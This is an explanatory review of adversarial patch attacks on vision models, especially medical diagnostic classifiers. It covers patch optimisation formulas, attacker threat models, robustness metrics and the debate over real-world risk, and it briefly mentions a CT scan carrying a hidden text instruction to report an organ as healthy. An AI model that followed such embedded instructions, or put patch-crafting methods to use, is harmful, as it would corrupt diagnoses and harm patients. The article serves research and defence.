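# Adversarial patches in medical imaging and other safety-critical vision systems

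## What adversarial patches are and how robustness to them is measured

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers only part of an image and is optimised to make an image-recognition model make mistakes. It may look like a sticker, a badge or a square of coloured noise. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack with a tabletop demonstration. A widely used model labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. The researchers then put a small printed sticker on the table, and the model labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

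Adversarial patches are a type of adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. Such models now help to read medical scans, screen baggage, analyse aerial images, and detect pedestrians and road signs from a moving car. How much a patch matters in these settings depends on details that vary between experiments, starting with the task the model performs.

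### From pixels to an answer

A vision model receives a digital image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or about 150,000 numbers in total. A classifier, the simplest kind of model, passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce one score for each possible label. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

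Training sets the weights in those layers. An algorithm compares the model's answer with the correct label and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. Together, these directions of change are called the gradient. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels, to find which small change to each pixel would make a wrong label more probable.

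An object detector draws a labelled box round each object it finds. It typically scores many candidate boxes and keeps those above a confidence threshold, so hiding a person means lowering the score of every box that would have covered them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, rates detectors as harder targets than classifiers because the attack must succeed across multiple boxes of different scales. A segmentation model labels each pixel, for instance to outline an organ, so an attack may distort the outline without removing it. Brown and colleagues expected a detector or segmentation model to report their sticker as a toaster and treat the rest of the scene normally. Attacks on detectors therefore use different objectives, such as lowering the confidence of every "person" box.

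### Faint noise and visible patches

Most early work on adversarial examples used imperceptible perturbations, which are faint changes spread over the whole image. The attacker adds a pattern δ to the image x, giving x' = x + δ, and caps the change to any pixel value at a small number ε. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, set ε at 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about five steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, too little for a person to see. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) points out that such noise loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes. It therefore mainly suits an attacker who can edit the image file.

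A patch removes the cap on how much a pixel may change and instead limits where the changes fall. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, express this with a mask:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image and x' is the patched one. The mask m is a grid of the same size that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The pattern δ supplies the patch's pixel values, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The formula keeps the original pixel where m is 0 and replaces it with the pixel from δ where m is 1. Because the patch replaces what was underneath, its size and position matter a great deal, and it can do some harm merely by covering something important.

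### How Brown and colleagues compute a patch

The method looks for one pattern that works on average over a great many pictures and placements. Formally, the finished patch p̂ is

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The label ŷ is the one the attacker wants, such as "toaster". The operator A rotates and rescales the pattern p according to t, then pastes it onto image x at location l. Pr is the probability that the classifier assigns to ŷ for the patched image. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations, and "arg max" means the pattern p for which that average is highest.

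In practice, a program does this by repeating a few steps. It samples a training image, a position, a rotation and a scale, pastes in the current pattern, and runs the classifier to get the log probability of the target label. It then computes the gradient of that log probability with respect to the pattern's pixels and changes them slightly in the direction that increases it.

Using the logarithm of the probability favors patterns that have a steady effect across pictures. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 on half the pictures and 0.01 on the rest, while another gives it 0.5 on all of them. The average probability is 0.5 for both, but the average logarithm is about −2.3 for the first and −0.7 for the second, so the second scores higher.

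Averaging over images makes the patch universal, meaning that one pattern works on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen. A pattern that worked only against a plain background would do badly on most of the sampled images. Averaging over positions, rotations and scales also makes the patch tolerant of movement. Karmon and colleagues first computed patterns without averaging, for one image and one location, and moving such a pattern by a single pixel was enough to bring back the original label with high confidence. When they instead drew a random location and one of 100 training images at every step, the resulting patterns worked on new images too.

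The averaging technique comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), in which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues named it expectation over transformation. They applied it to whole objects, not patches. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern they optimised over simulated viewpoints, lighting, camera noise and printing errors, so that a classifier would label it a rifle. Tolerating a wider range of distortions generally requires a stronger pattern, and the tolerance may not extend to distortions left out of the simulation. Brown and colleagues advised readers to keep their printable sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

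They ran their main tests digitally on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places in 400 test images. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was far less effective than the computed patterns, so the effect does not come from simply showing the model a toaster.

Papers usually give patch size as a share of the image's area, which makes patches sound smaller than they look. A square patch covering 1% of a 224×224 image is about 22×22 pixels, a tenth of the image's width. On an X-ray image covering 40 cm of a patient's chest, it would measure about 4 cm across. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, tested patches of 1% to 4% each. Karmon and colleagues used patches of 42×42 pixels in a 299×299 image, about 2%. They report that Brown and colleagues' patches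 had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of tests, even with full access to the model, and about 35% of the image when disguised as something innocuous. The comparison is a little unfair to Brown and colleagues, whose patches had to work when rotated and rescaled. Karmon and colleagues did not attempt a physical attack.

The two groups also disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier must give one label to an image of several things, so it learns to detect the most salient one, and the patch is more salient to it than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by computing which pixel changes would undo the error. Much of the correction fell outside the patch, and in some images little of it fell on the patch. This counts against the salience account, at least for small patches, and suggests that methods for identifying which pixels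 drove a model's answer may not reveal where the patch is. The evidence is indirect, though, because the pixels that would need to change to correct an answer need not be the ones that caused it.

### What the attacker knows, and where the attacker acts

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit images and read the model's outputs. NIST reports that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, which is also black-box, the attacker computes a patch on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box.

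White-box testing is useful even though few real attackers would have such access, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed one, while the reverse does not hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) follows a long-standing principle of security engineering that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

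Researchers use "black-box" for attacks that assume different levels of knowledge about the target. Brown and colleagues computed a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth with a different architecture. Finlayson and colleagues computed theirs on a separately trained network with the same architecture as the target, which is closer to grey-box under NIST's scheme. The second attack is easier, so the two results are not equivalent.

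A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The distinction disappears for a model with only two labels, such as "diseased" and "healthy", but the direction of the error still matters. An attacker seeking payment for an unnecessary operation needs healthy images to be classified as diseased, not the reverse.

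The attacker must also get the pattern into the image. There are three main places to do this along the path from the subject, through the lens and sensor, to the stored file and then the model.

- **The subject or scene.** The attacker places a printed pattern on or near the object, or wears it. The pattern then has to survive printing, distance, angle and light.
- **The camera.** *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for the lens, which leaves the photographed objects untouched. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist fixing a patch to the lens of a retinal camera. A digital fingerprint taken at the moment of capture, meant to expose later editing, would not expose this, because the pattern is in the image from the start.
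- **The stored file.** The attacker sets the pixels exactly as computed, but needs access to the computer systems that hold or carry the image.

The first two are physical attacks and the last is a digital attack. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, pasted all their patches in digitally, and say that "physical" describes the threat, not the test. The distinction can greatly affect the measured success rate. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, photographed them from many viewpoints, and compared the results with patches pasted into matching images. Within a metre and at angles beyond 45 degrees, the pasted patches succeeded about 60% of the time and the printed ones 0.2%. At three metres or more, pasting understated the risk. Averaged over all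 views, the two rates were fairly close, at 52% and 45%, so an overall figure can hide large errors in both directions.

### Measures of robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Carlini and colleagues explain that finding the true worst case usually takes too much computation, so researchers approximate it with the attacks they have, and a better attack may lower the measured robust accuracy. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it is the share of images for which a proof guarantees the correct answer against any patch up to a stated size. *PatchCleanser* (2021) is one defence that comes with such proofs.

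Attack success rate is the most quoted measure, but its definition varies the most. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, defines it as the share of all adversarial images that the model gets wrong. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) counts only images that the model got right without a patch. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of radar images, does the same but calls the measure "fooling rate". For photographs of real objects, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) also requires that the model was right about a clean photograph taken from the same distance and angle.

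Some researchers also correct for errors that the optimised pattern did not cause. Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one and call the result attack gain. Liang and colleagues paste in a plain grey square the same size as the patch and count only the images on which the model still succeeds, which removes the effect of covering part of the subject. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) uses random patches for comparison.

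A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change the result. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 clean images right. With a grey square it gets 72 right, all of them among the original 80. With an adversarial patch it gets 20 right, all of them among the 72. Of the 60 images it got right when clean but wrong with the patch, it gave 45 the label the attacker wanted.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
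|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Success rate, all patched images | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Success rate, images right before the attack | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Success rate, images right with a grey square | 52 of 72 | 72% |
| Targeted success rate, images right before the attack | 45 of 80 | 56% |
| Attack gain | 80% − 20% | 60 points |

The same patch, model and images give a success rate between 56% and 80%, depending on how it is defined. Under the all-images definition, the rate would be 20% even without a patch.

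Published success rates show similar spreads depending on what counts as success. Karmon and colleagues reported that 79% of their single-image patterns produced the target label with at least 90% confidence. The figure rose to 91% when the target label only had to rank first, and to 98% when any wrong label counted. In 100 photographs of the turtle made by Athalye and colleagues, the classifier labelled 82 as "rifle", 16 as something else wrong and 2 as "turtle", so the success rate is 82% if only "rifle" counts and 98% if any wrong label does.

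Attack success rates also depend on patch size. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) found that success against one ImageNet classifier rose steadily with size and came close to 100% at 64×64 pixels, about 8% of a 224×224 image. A success rate measured at one size is therefore a poor guide to other sizes, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes curves that plot accuracy against attack strength as a fuller alternative. Differences in what attackers can do are harder to correct for, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates directly when attackers' abilities or goals differ.

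Intersection over union is the usual test of whether a detector has found an object. It is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A value of at least 0.5 normally counts as a detection. Two boxes of equal size have a value of exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. Liang and colleagues divide failures into omission (no box), substitution (a box around the patch) and displacement (a box somewhere else). The system that receives the output can identify only omission as a failure, because the other two still produce a well-formed box. Segmentation studies commonly measure a similar overlap between the predicted and correct regions.

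In video, the timing of an attack's successes also matters. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) measures success frame by frame as a car approaches the patch, and reports the fall in the detection rate and the longest run of consecutive frames in which the attack succeeds. The length of the run matters because a 50% success rate could mean that the model fails on every other frame or throughout the second half of the approach.

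Medical papers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A diagnostic model gives each image a score for disease, and a clinic picks a threshold above which a score counts as positive. The curve plots the share of diseased images caught against the share of healthy images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

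Finlayson and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.000 for several attacks on medical models, which means that every diseased image scores lower than every healthy one, a worse result than guessing. For example, if two diseased images score 0.2 and 0.3 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.9, all four pairs of a diseased and a healthy image are in the wrong order. To reverse the ranking, the attacker has to lower the scores of diseased images and raise those of healthy ones, which requires knowing the correct label for each image. A single patch that pushed every image towards "diseased" would raise all the scores and could leave their order much as it was, even if the model classified every patient as ill.

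Accuracy can also be high when AUROC is low. In one of Finlayson and colleagues' control tests, a patch made from an ordinary chest X-ray left accuracy at 92.1% but AUROC at 0.539, barely better than chance. That can happen when healthy images far outnumber diseased ones, because a model that labels nearly every image healthy is usually right.

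## Three views of how exposed medical imaging is

Researchers broadly agree that patches can fool medical image models in the laboratory, but they disagree about how much this matters in a hospital. Some hold that medicine is more exposed than other fields because it has both strong motives for fraud and technical conditions that suit an attacker. Critics, mostly from machine-learning security, consider the threat overstated or badly framed, since a real attacker would usually have an easier way to get the same result. Others care less about attackers and value patches as a test of how a model handles unexpected marks in an image. The views overlap, and Samuel Finlayson, who led an early paper warning about the risk in medicine, has endorsed parts of all three.

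### The case that medicine is unusually exposed

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that medicine may be "uniquely susceptible" to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) presented the argument to doctors and policymakers in *Science*. Both papers begin with the money at stake. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers already require test results as proof of a diagnosis before they pay some claims. The 2018 paper predicts that they will also require an algorithm's confirmation, which would let anyone able to manipulate the algorithm influence whether a claim is paid.

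Several parties might want to fool a medical imaging model. A dermatologist who is paid per procedure gains when a model calls a harmless mole malignant. One dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. A drug company gains if a model measures tumours as smaller after treatment. An insurer gains if a model misses a condition, such as mild diabetic eye disease, that would oblige the insurer to pay for surgery.

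The *Science* article adds evidence that people in healthcare already shape their data to suit an algorithm. Its main example is billing. Upcoding means billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. Other adjustments involve no false statement. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to bill instead for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure. Finlayson and colleagues see these practices as a sign that the incentives for more sophisticated attacks may already exist.

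The first technical point in the argument is that specialists often disagree about what a scan shows, so a reviewer may have no settled answer to check the model's answer against. An attacker who altered only borderline images would be very hard to catch, even if an expert looked at every one.

Clinics also take images in a standard way, with fixed positioning and exposure. Some researchers expected attacks on self-driving cars to remain a curiosity because viewpoints and light change. Chest X-rays vary much less in these ways. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that this regularity could also help defenders, who can tailor a defence to one kind of image.

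Many medical models also start from the same few public networks, which developers pretrain on ImageNet and then adjust to a medical task. An attacker can use one of these networks to build the substitute model for a transfer attack. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues later tested this idea on eye, radiology and pathology images in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020). They found that shared pretraining could greatly help an attack transfer, and that differences in training data weakened the attack. A model trained on a hospital's private data should therefore be harder to attack than one built entirely from public networks and data.

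Finally, hospitals replace software slowly. In 2013 most US hospitals still coded diseases with a scheme published in 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990. Switching cost large centres up to $20 million each. A weakness in a widely installed image model could likewise persist for years. Hospital networks can also give attackers access. According to *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), more than 90% of healthcare institutions use a digital archive for their scans, and many of these archives lack modern security features. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers. However, being able to view a scan does not necessarily let an attacker alter it on its way to a model.

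In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson wrote that attacks on imaging systems were not yet very realistic, because no insurer or regulator seemed to be using image models for approvals. Insurers mostly applied machine learning to billing claims, which is why the *Science* article says less about images than the 2018 paper does. Finlayson also thought it unlikely that anyone would use such attacks to hurt patients, because researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to do it.

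Part of the prediction about insurers has since come true. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI decides whether Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, will cover certain treatments. One 83-year-old was refused a steroid injection for back pain three times. Decisions like this give doctors a reason to study what the software accepts. But the pilot does not have a model read a scan and release a payment, the arrangement that would reward someone for using a patch.

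### The case that the threat is overstated

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raise the general objection by asking whether someone with a given goal would choose an adversarial example over the alternatives. Their best-known case is a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light, and already happens, whereas computing a subtle pattern takes expertise and the pattern may fail on the car's actual model. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding ticket has to get past both the software and the people who review the photographs, so a spray that makes the number plate unreadable is a better choice than a pattern that fools only the software.

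None of their worked examples comes from medicine, and they mainly criticized research on imperceptible perturbations. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need a change too small to see, and found none. That part of the criticism does not apply to visible patches, but an attacker would still need a reason to use a patch instead of a simpler method.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that altering a patient's scan is harder than altering the written record. An attacker who wanted to change a diagnosis from benign to cancer, or the reverse, would need considerably more effort to break into a hospital's systems and alter the scan undetected than to change the record to the same effect. An attacker with that access could also replace the scan with another patient's instead of computing an adversarial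 change.

Finlayson and colleagues had anticipated that cheats might submit other people's images. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can identify a person much as fingerprints do, so an insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones. But an adversarial pattern can leave the identifying features intact. The *Science* article describes a hypothetical insurer that requires a photograph of a mole before paying for its removal. Cheats first send photographs of other people's moles, then switch to adversarial patterns when the insurer begins to check identities.

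This is a good answer when an insurer checks images from a doctor it does not trust. It does not address the point about written records, because an intruder who can change the diagnosis directly has no need to fool a model. It also does not address forgery. Bortsova and colleagues considered forged signs of disease a less likely method than adversarial noise, because realistic forgeries were hard to make. They wrote before today's image generators, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses such generators to attack chest X-ray models.

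The two sides nearly agree on what a dishonest doctor would do. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits genuine, unaltered inputs and hopes the model gets one wrong. Finlayson's FAQ suggests that many doctors who would never submit a fake image might be comfortable rotating a real one, or choosing the most favourable of the many they take of a patient. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of images and a doctor has ten to choose from. If the errors were independent, the chance that the model gets at least one wrong would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A defence that raised the model's ordinary error rate to 10% would raise that chance to about 65%. Errors on pictures of the same mole are not independent, so the true figures would probably be lower, but the method needs no expertise and leaves no trace in the file.

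Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, qualified this argument by noting that in security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and transfer them to other models. A universal patch does well on all three, while an attacker who relies on a photograph that happens to be misclassified has to find a new one for every patient.

Critics also object that published attacks assume too much access to the model. According to *CoRPA* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, an attacker is very unlikely to know a diagnostic model's internal details. White-box experiments, which assume that knowledge, are still common. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) bases its call for mandatory robustness testing of medical AI on experiments that mainly simulated white-box attacks. Raff and colleagues consider white-box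 attacks of this kind impractical against most organisations, because anyone with so much access probably has easier ways to do damage. But they consider grey-box and black-box versions realistic, partly because so many vision models start from public ImageNet networks. They agree with Finlayson on that point.

Evidence about how attackers behave comes mostly from other fields. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who subvert machine-learning systems use simple tactics. They obtained data from a security company whose software for detecting fraudulent websites was unsure about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the software's training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks that had been around for decades. The researchers also found that only three of 88 papers on adversarial machine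 learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 gave the cost of an attack or defence in dollars.

Raff and colleagues put costs into a simple model of their own. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked images wrong only as often as any others. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

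z = A × p

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model with accuracy below 94.05% would therefore do more harm than good, even ignoring the expense of training it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an error caused by an attacker is as bad as an ordinary one. If it were ten times as bad, the same model would justify giving up about 8.7 points of accuracy. The result also depends on p, which nobody has measured for medical imaging.

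### The search for a real attack

The *Science* article reported in 2019 that no cutting-edge adversarial attack had yet come to light in healthcare. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and reported in February 2023 that they had found no incident in any field that stemmed from adversarial examples. They still left open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

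Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, none of them medical. Most came from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. They write that health institutions do not yet seem to suffer such attacks, because they take a lot of effort and bring little benefit, and because criminals concentrate on ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

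In one of the eight cases, a Chinese government tax office used face recognition to validate invoices. Criminals stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfake software to pass the check, and obtained $77 million. Finlayson would expect fraud where a payout depends on an image model, but the criminals used forged images and did not need an adversarial pattern, as the critics would expect.

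A search of news from 2025 and 2026 found one claim of a real attack on medical image AI, but it is too poorly sourced to count as a documented case. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an intruder who altered between 340 and 400 chest X-rays at a hospital trust in the east of England over about six weeks, so that a screening model would miss disease. The article calls the incident confirmed but does not name the trust, the software supplier or any source, and the search found no other outlet reporting it. Even if the account is true, it describes an imperceptible perturbation added to stored files, not a patch.

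Better-documented attacks on radiology departments are of more familiar kinds, such as ransomware and phishing. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports on new guidelines from US radiology bodies that respond to a surge in cyberattacks. Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* describes a case, presented at a 2026 radiology congress, in which a single phishing email forced a county's health service to work with pen and paper for months. The article also reproduces an image from a 2025 research paper of a CT scan with a hidden text instruction to report the organ as healthy.

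The lack of cases counts against any claim that such attacks are common. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if image models began to decide payments, the future that the 2018 warning was about, because few attackers would have had a reason to act before then. Imperceptible changes to borderline scans could also go unnoticed indefinitely, but a visible patch stays in the stored image for any later reviewer to find. The absence of cases is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against the use of patches than against the use of faint noise.

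### Patches as a stress test

Some researchers think the main reason to study patches is that they reveal how a model can fail, whether or not anyone would ever use one. Medical images contain many marks that have nothing to do with disease, such as ink, implants and scanner faults. If a small computed pattern can overturn a diagnosis, one of these might too. Finlayson's FAQ argues similarly that adversarial methods measure worst-case performance on unfamiliar data and show that models have not learned which changes to an image should make no difference. Finlayson ranked attacks well below more ordinary failures, such as errors on patients unlike those in the training data.

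Gilmer and colleagues, who are among the critics, reach a similar conclusion. They write that errors found by an optimising attacker are "still just errors" and worth removing where possible. They support this with a small experiment on a model that reads handwritten digits. Its developers had hardened it against faint noise, and it had resisted many attempts to break it. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle often caused a mistake, with a median of six tries per image and no knowledge of the model. Such a line resembles a pen mark or a wire on an X-ray much more than it resembles a computed pattern.

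Resistance to patches is better evidence of how a model will handle natural marks than failure on a patch is. If a model gives the right answer whatever pattern fills a certain region, it will also give the right answer when ink falls there. But a model that fails on one computed pattern may still handle ink correctly, because the attacker searched for the worst pattern available. The *Science* article points out that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident, and Brown and colleagues' toaster control suggests that ordinary marks are also much weaker than computed patches. A patch test can therefore reveal a weakness without showing how often patients would encounter it.

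For this reason, Raff and colleagues defend attack research as basic science that helps explain what models learn and why, but they do not expect it to do much for systems in use. Anyone who wants to use patches as a safety test for hospitals has to show that models that resist them also make fewer mistakes on real artefacts.

### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can help to answer.

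1. How badly does a patch break a medical model, especially when the attacker has no access to it? The warning about medicine needs large effects without inside knowledge.
2. Are medical models more fragile than models of everyday images? If they are not, the claim that medicine is special has to rest on motives, standardised capture and slow-moving hospital software.
3. Do attacks survive real image capture? Fixed positioning should make a clinic easier to attack than a road, and physical tests can also show whether ink and implants cause similar errors.
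4. Would anyone notice? Much depends on whether a clinician looks at the image and whether other checks surround the model.
5. Do defences work, and how much clean accuracy do they cost? Where attacks are rare, even a small loss may be too much.

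## How medical models fare when a patch is added to the image file

The main evidence on visible patches in medical images is still a 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues. Patches cut the accuracy of three diagnostic models from about 90% to almost zero, even when the researchers computed them on a separately trained copy of the model. However, the patches were large, and the copy closely resembled the model being attacked. Later work on medical images has mostly tested faint noise or written text rather than visible patches.

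### Three diagnostic models

Each of the three models sorts images into two classes. The first checks photographs of the back of the eye for referable diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina serious enough to need a specialist. The second checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall. The third distinguishes melanoma from benign moles in magnified photographs of skin.

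The researchers started from ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a copy for each task on public medical images. On unaltered images, the models did about as well as the well-known published systems they were built to imitate, although the melanoma model was somewhat weaker, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.91 to 0.94.

For each task, the researchers used Brown and colleagues' method to compute two universal patches, one to push the model's answer towards "diseased" and the other towards "healthy". Their released program, *craft_attack_patch.py*, pastes each patch only onto test images whose correct answer is the opposite. The accuracies below combine the results for both patches.

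| Test images | Diabetic retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary image as a patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Imperceptible perturbation, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imperceptible perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

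The black-box patches did nearly as much damage as the white-box ones. On X-rays and skin photographs, they also did more damage than black-box perturbations, even though the researchers computed a new perturbation for every image but reused the same patches. Averaging over many images and positions may have made the patches less dependent on quirks of the substitute network, which would help them transfer. The patches' size may also have helped.

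The models were confident in their wrong answers. With white-box patches, their average confidence was at least 98.8%, compared with 90.4% to 96.1% on unaltered images. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore have caught few of these errors. Black-box patches on X-rays were a partial exception, as the models' confidence averaged 83.3%.

For the control, the researchers pasted in ordinary medical images at the same scale. To make the control as strong as possible, they chose the images that the model rated most likely to belong to the target class. The control patch for "melanoma", for example, was a photograph that the model rated very likely to be melanoma. These patches reduced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on retinal images, 2.8 on X-rays and 20.1 on skin photographs.

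The control patches covered just as much of the image as the adversarial patches and showed typical examples of the target class, but they had a much smaller effect. The near-total failure under adversarial patches therefore cannot be explained simply by the loss of part of the image, or by the model reporting a disease visible inside the patch.

Ordinary patches may also be harmful, since the control reduced the AUROC on skin photographs from 0.858 to 0.482, about the same as guessing. Some of that loss probably came from the patch covering the mole and some from its content, which the researchers had chosen to mislead the model. A plain grey disc would have helped separate the two effects, but they did not report results for one.

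### How demanding the test was

Finlayson and colleagues give the size of their patches only as a "scaling parameter" of 0.4. In the released program, the patch is a disc whose diameter is that fraction of the image's width, so it covers π/4 × 0.4², or about 12.6%, of the image. The disc is about 90 pixels across in a 224×224 image, and would be about 16 cm across on an X-ray image covering 40 cm of a patient's chest. It has six times the area of Karmon and colleagues' patches, but is close to the 10% or so of the image that Brown and colleagues' patches had to cover on everyday photographs.

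The program places the whole disc at random inside the frame, and it covers the exact centre of the image about 35% of the time. Moles are often near the centre of skin photographs, which may be why the control did the most damage on these images.

The researchers reported results for only one patch size, so their experiment cannot show how quickly the effect fades as the patch shrinks. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023), changing just one pixel was enough to produce adversarial images in nearly every type of medical dataset tested. But a one-pixel attacker normally looks for a pixel and colour that work on one particular image, which is much easier than finding a pattern that works on every image.

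The black-box test was also fairly easy for the attacker, because the substitute model had the same architecture as the target and Finlayson and colleagues mention no difference in its training data. An outsider attacking a commercial product trained on a hospital's private scans therefore probably could not reduce accuracy to the 1% to 10% seen in the test.

Finlayson writes in the notes to *adversarial medicine*, the public repository for the experiment's code, that results on Inception, a different network design, were almost identical. The weakness is therefore not limited to ResNet-50. The notes do not cover patches computed on one design and tested on the other, which would have been a harder test of transfer.

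Finlayson also warns of "big problems" in the datasets and trusts the models only as proofs of concept. The experiment is good evidence that a large patch can defeat a standard type of medical classifier, but much weaker evidence about small patches or about products that hospitals use.

### Patches disguised as cells

A disc covering an eighth of the image would be obvious to anyone who looked at it. In *Attacking CNNs in Histopathology with SNAP*, Kumar, Sharma and Narayan (2024) tried to make a patch blend into histopathology images, which show tissue under a microscope. Their target was also a ResNet-50, which judged whether small images of lymph node tissue contained metastases (cancer that had spread from elsewhere).

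One attack divided the patch into cell-shaped pieces scattered across the image. The pieces used only colours found in the image, starting from its typical pink. An algorithm then optimised all the pieces together to make the model output "no metastasis".

Kumar and colleagues report that a patch lowered accuracy from 96.28% to 69.0%. However, 96.28% is the model's accuracy on its training images. On 2,000 validation images, which it had not trained on, its accuracy was 89.35%. The researchers do not say which set they attacked. If the 69.0% refers to validation images, the patch lowered accuracy by about 20 points. If it refers to training images, the drop is 27 points, but the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on new patients.

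Overall accuracy may also understate the harm, because this patch pushes every answer toward "no metastases". Correct answers on images without metastases should stay correct, so all the new errors should be missed cancers. If half the images contained metastases and the model got all the others right, an accuracy of 69% would mean that it missed 31 of every 50 images with cancer.

The study is a two-page student abstract on a single model. Kumar and colleagues report no control patch and do not give the total area of the pieces. They designed the pieces to blend in but did not test whether a pathologist would notice them.

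### Universal noise in pathology

Other researchers in pathology have tested universal attacks that use faint noise instead of a patch.

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) attacked a ResNet-18 model that detected tumour cells in breast tissue with an accuracy of 89% and an AUROC of 0.96. With full access to the model, they computed a single pattern from the training images and added it to 376 test images in which the model had correctly detected a tumour. The model then missed the tumour in 319 of them (84.8%). The researchers tested the pattern only on images with tumours, so the experiment does not show whether a single pattern could also cause false alarms.

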